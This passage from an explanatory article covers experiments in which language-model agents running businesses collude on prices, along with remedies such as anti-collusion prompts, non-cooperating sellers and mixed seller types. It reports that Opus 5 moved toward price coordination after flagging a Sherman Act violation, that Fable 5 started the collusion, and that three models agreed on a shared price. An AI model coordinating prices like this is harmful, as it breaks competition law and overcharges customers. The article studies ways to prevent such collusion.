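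Explicit instructions may help too. Keppo and colleagues report that agents running GPT-5-mini responded to prompts telling them to avoid collusion. Knowledge of the law alone is a weaker safeguard. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 at one point identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later moved toward similar coordination anyway. A prompt that says to do "whatever it takes" is a poor test of whether a model will obey the law, but a business owner might well write one.

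Another approach is to have some sellers in the market who won't cooperate with the others. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, studied firms that choose how much to produce and let total output determine the price. Firms run by language models produced too little, which kept prices high. Prices returned to the competitive level when only the few largest firms were required to choose the most profitable output given what the others had just produced. A firm that follows this rule can't take part in a cartel, because it never gives up immediate profit to keep future prices high.

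GPT-5.5 had a similar role in Andon Labs' arena, where it declined every invitation to collude. A cartel that leaves out even one competitor has trouble selling anything when customers go to the cheapest machine. Fable 5, which had started all the collusion, finished behind both of its rivals.

Mixing different kinds of seller can also reduce collusion, depending on how they differ. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices stayed close to the competitive level when a language model faced an algorithm that learned by trial and error, because the algorithm couldn't recognize the pattern in the model's prices as a signal to cooperate. Pairing a large model with a small one had almost no effect, because the small one followed the large one's lead.

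None of the experiments by Garra, by Keppo and colleagues, or by Deshpande and Jacobson let the sellers talk, and some of the remedies may not work when sellers can. Hiding a rival's past prices is less useful if the rival can report them. Sellers that can't read each other's price signals can agree on a price in plain English. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 agreed on $2.15 even though they came from three different companies.
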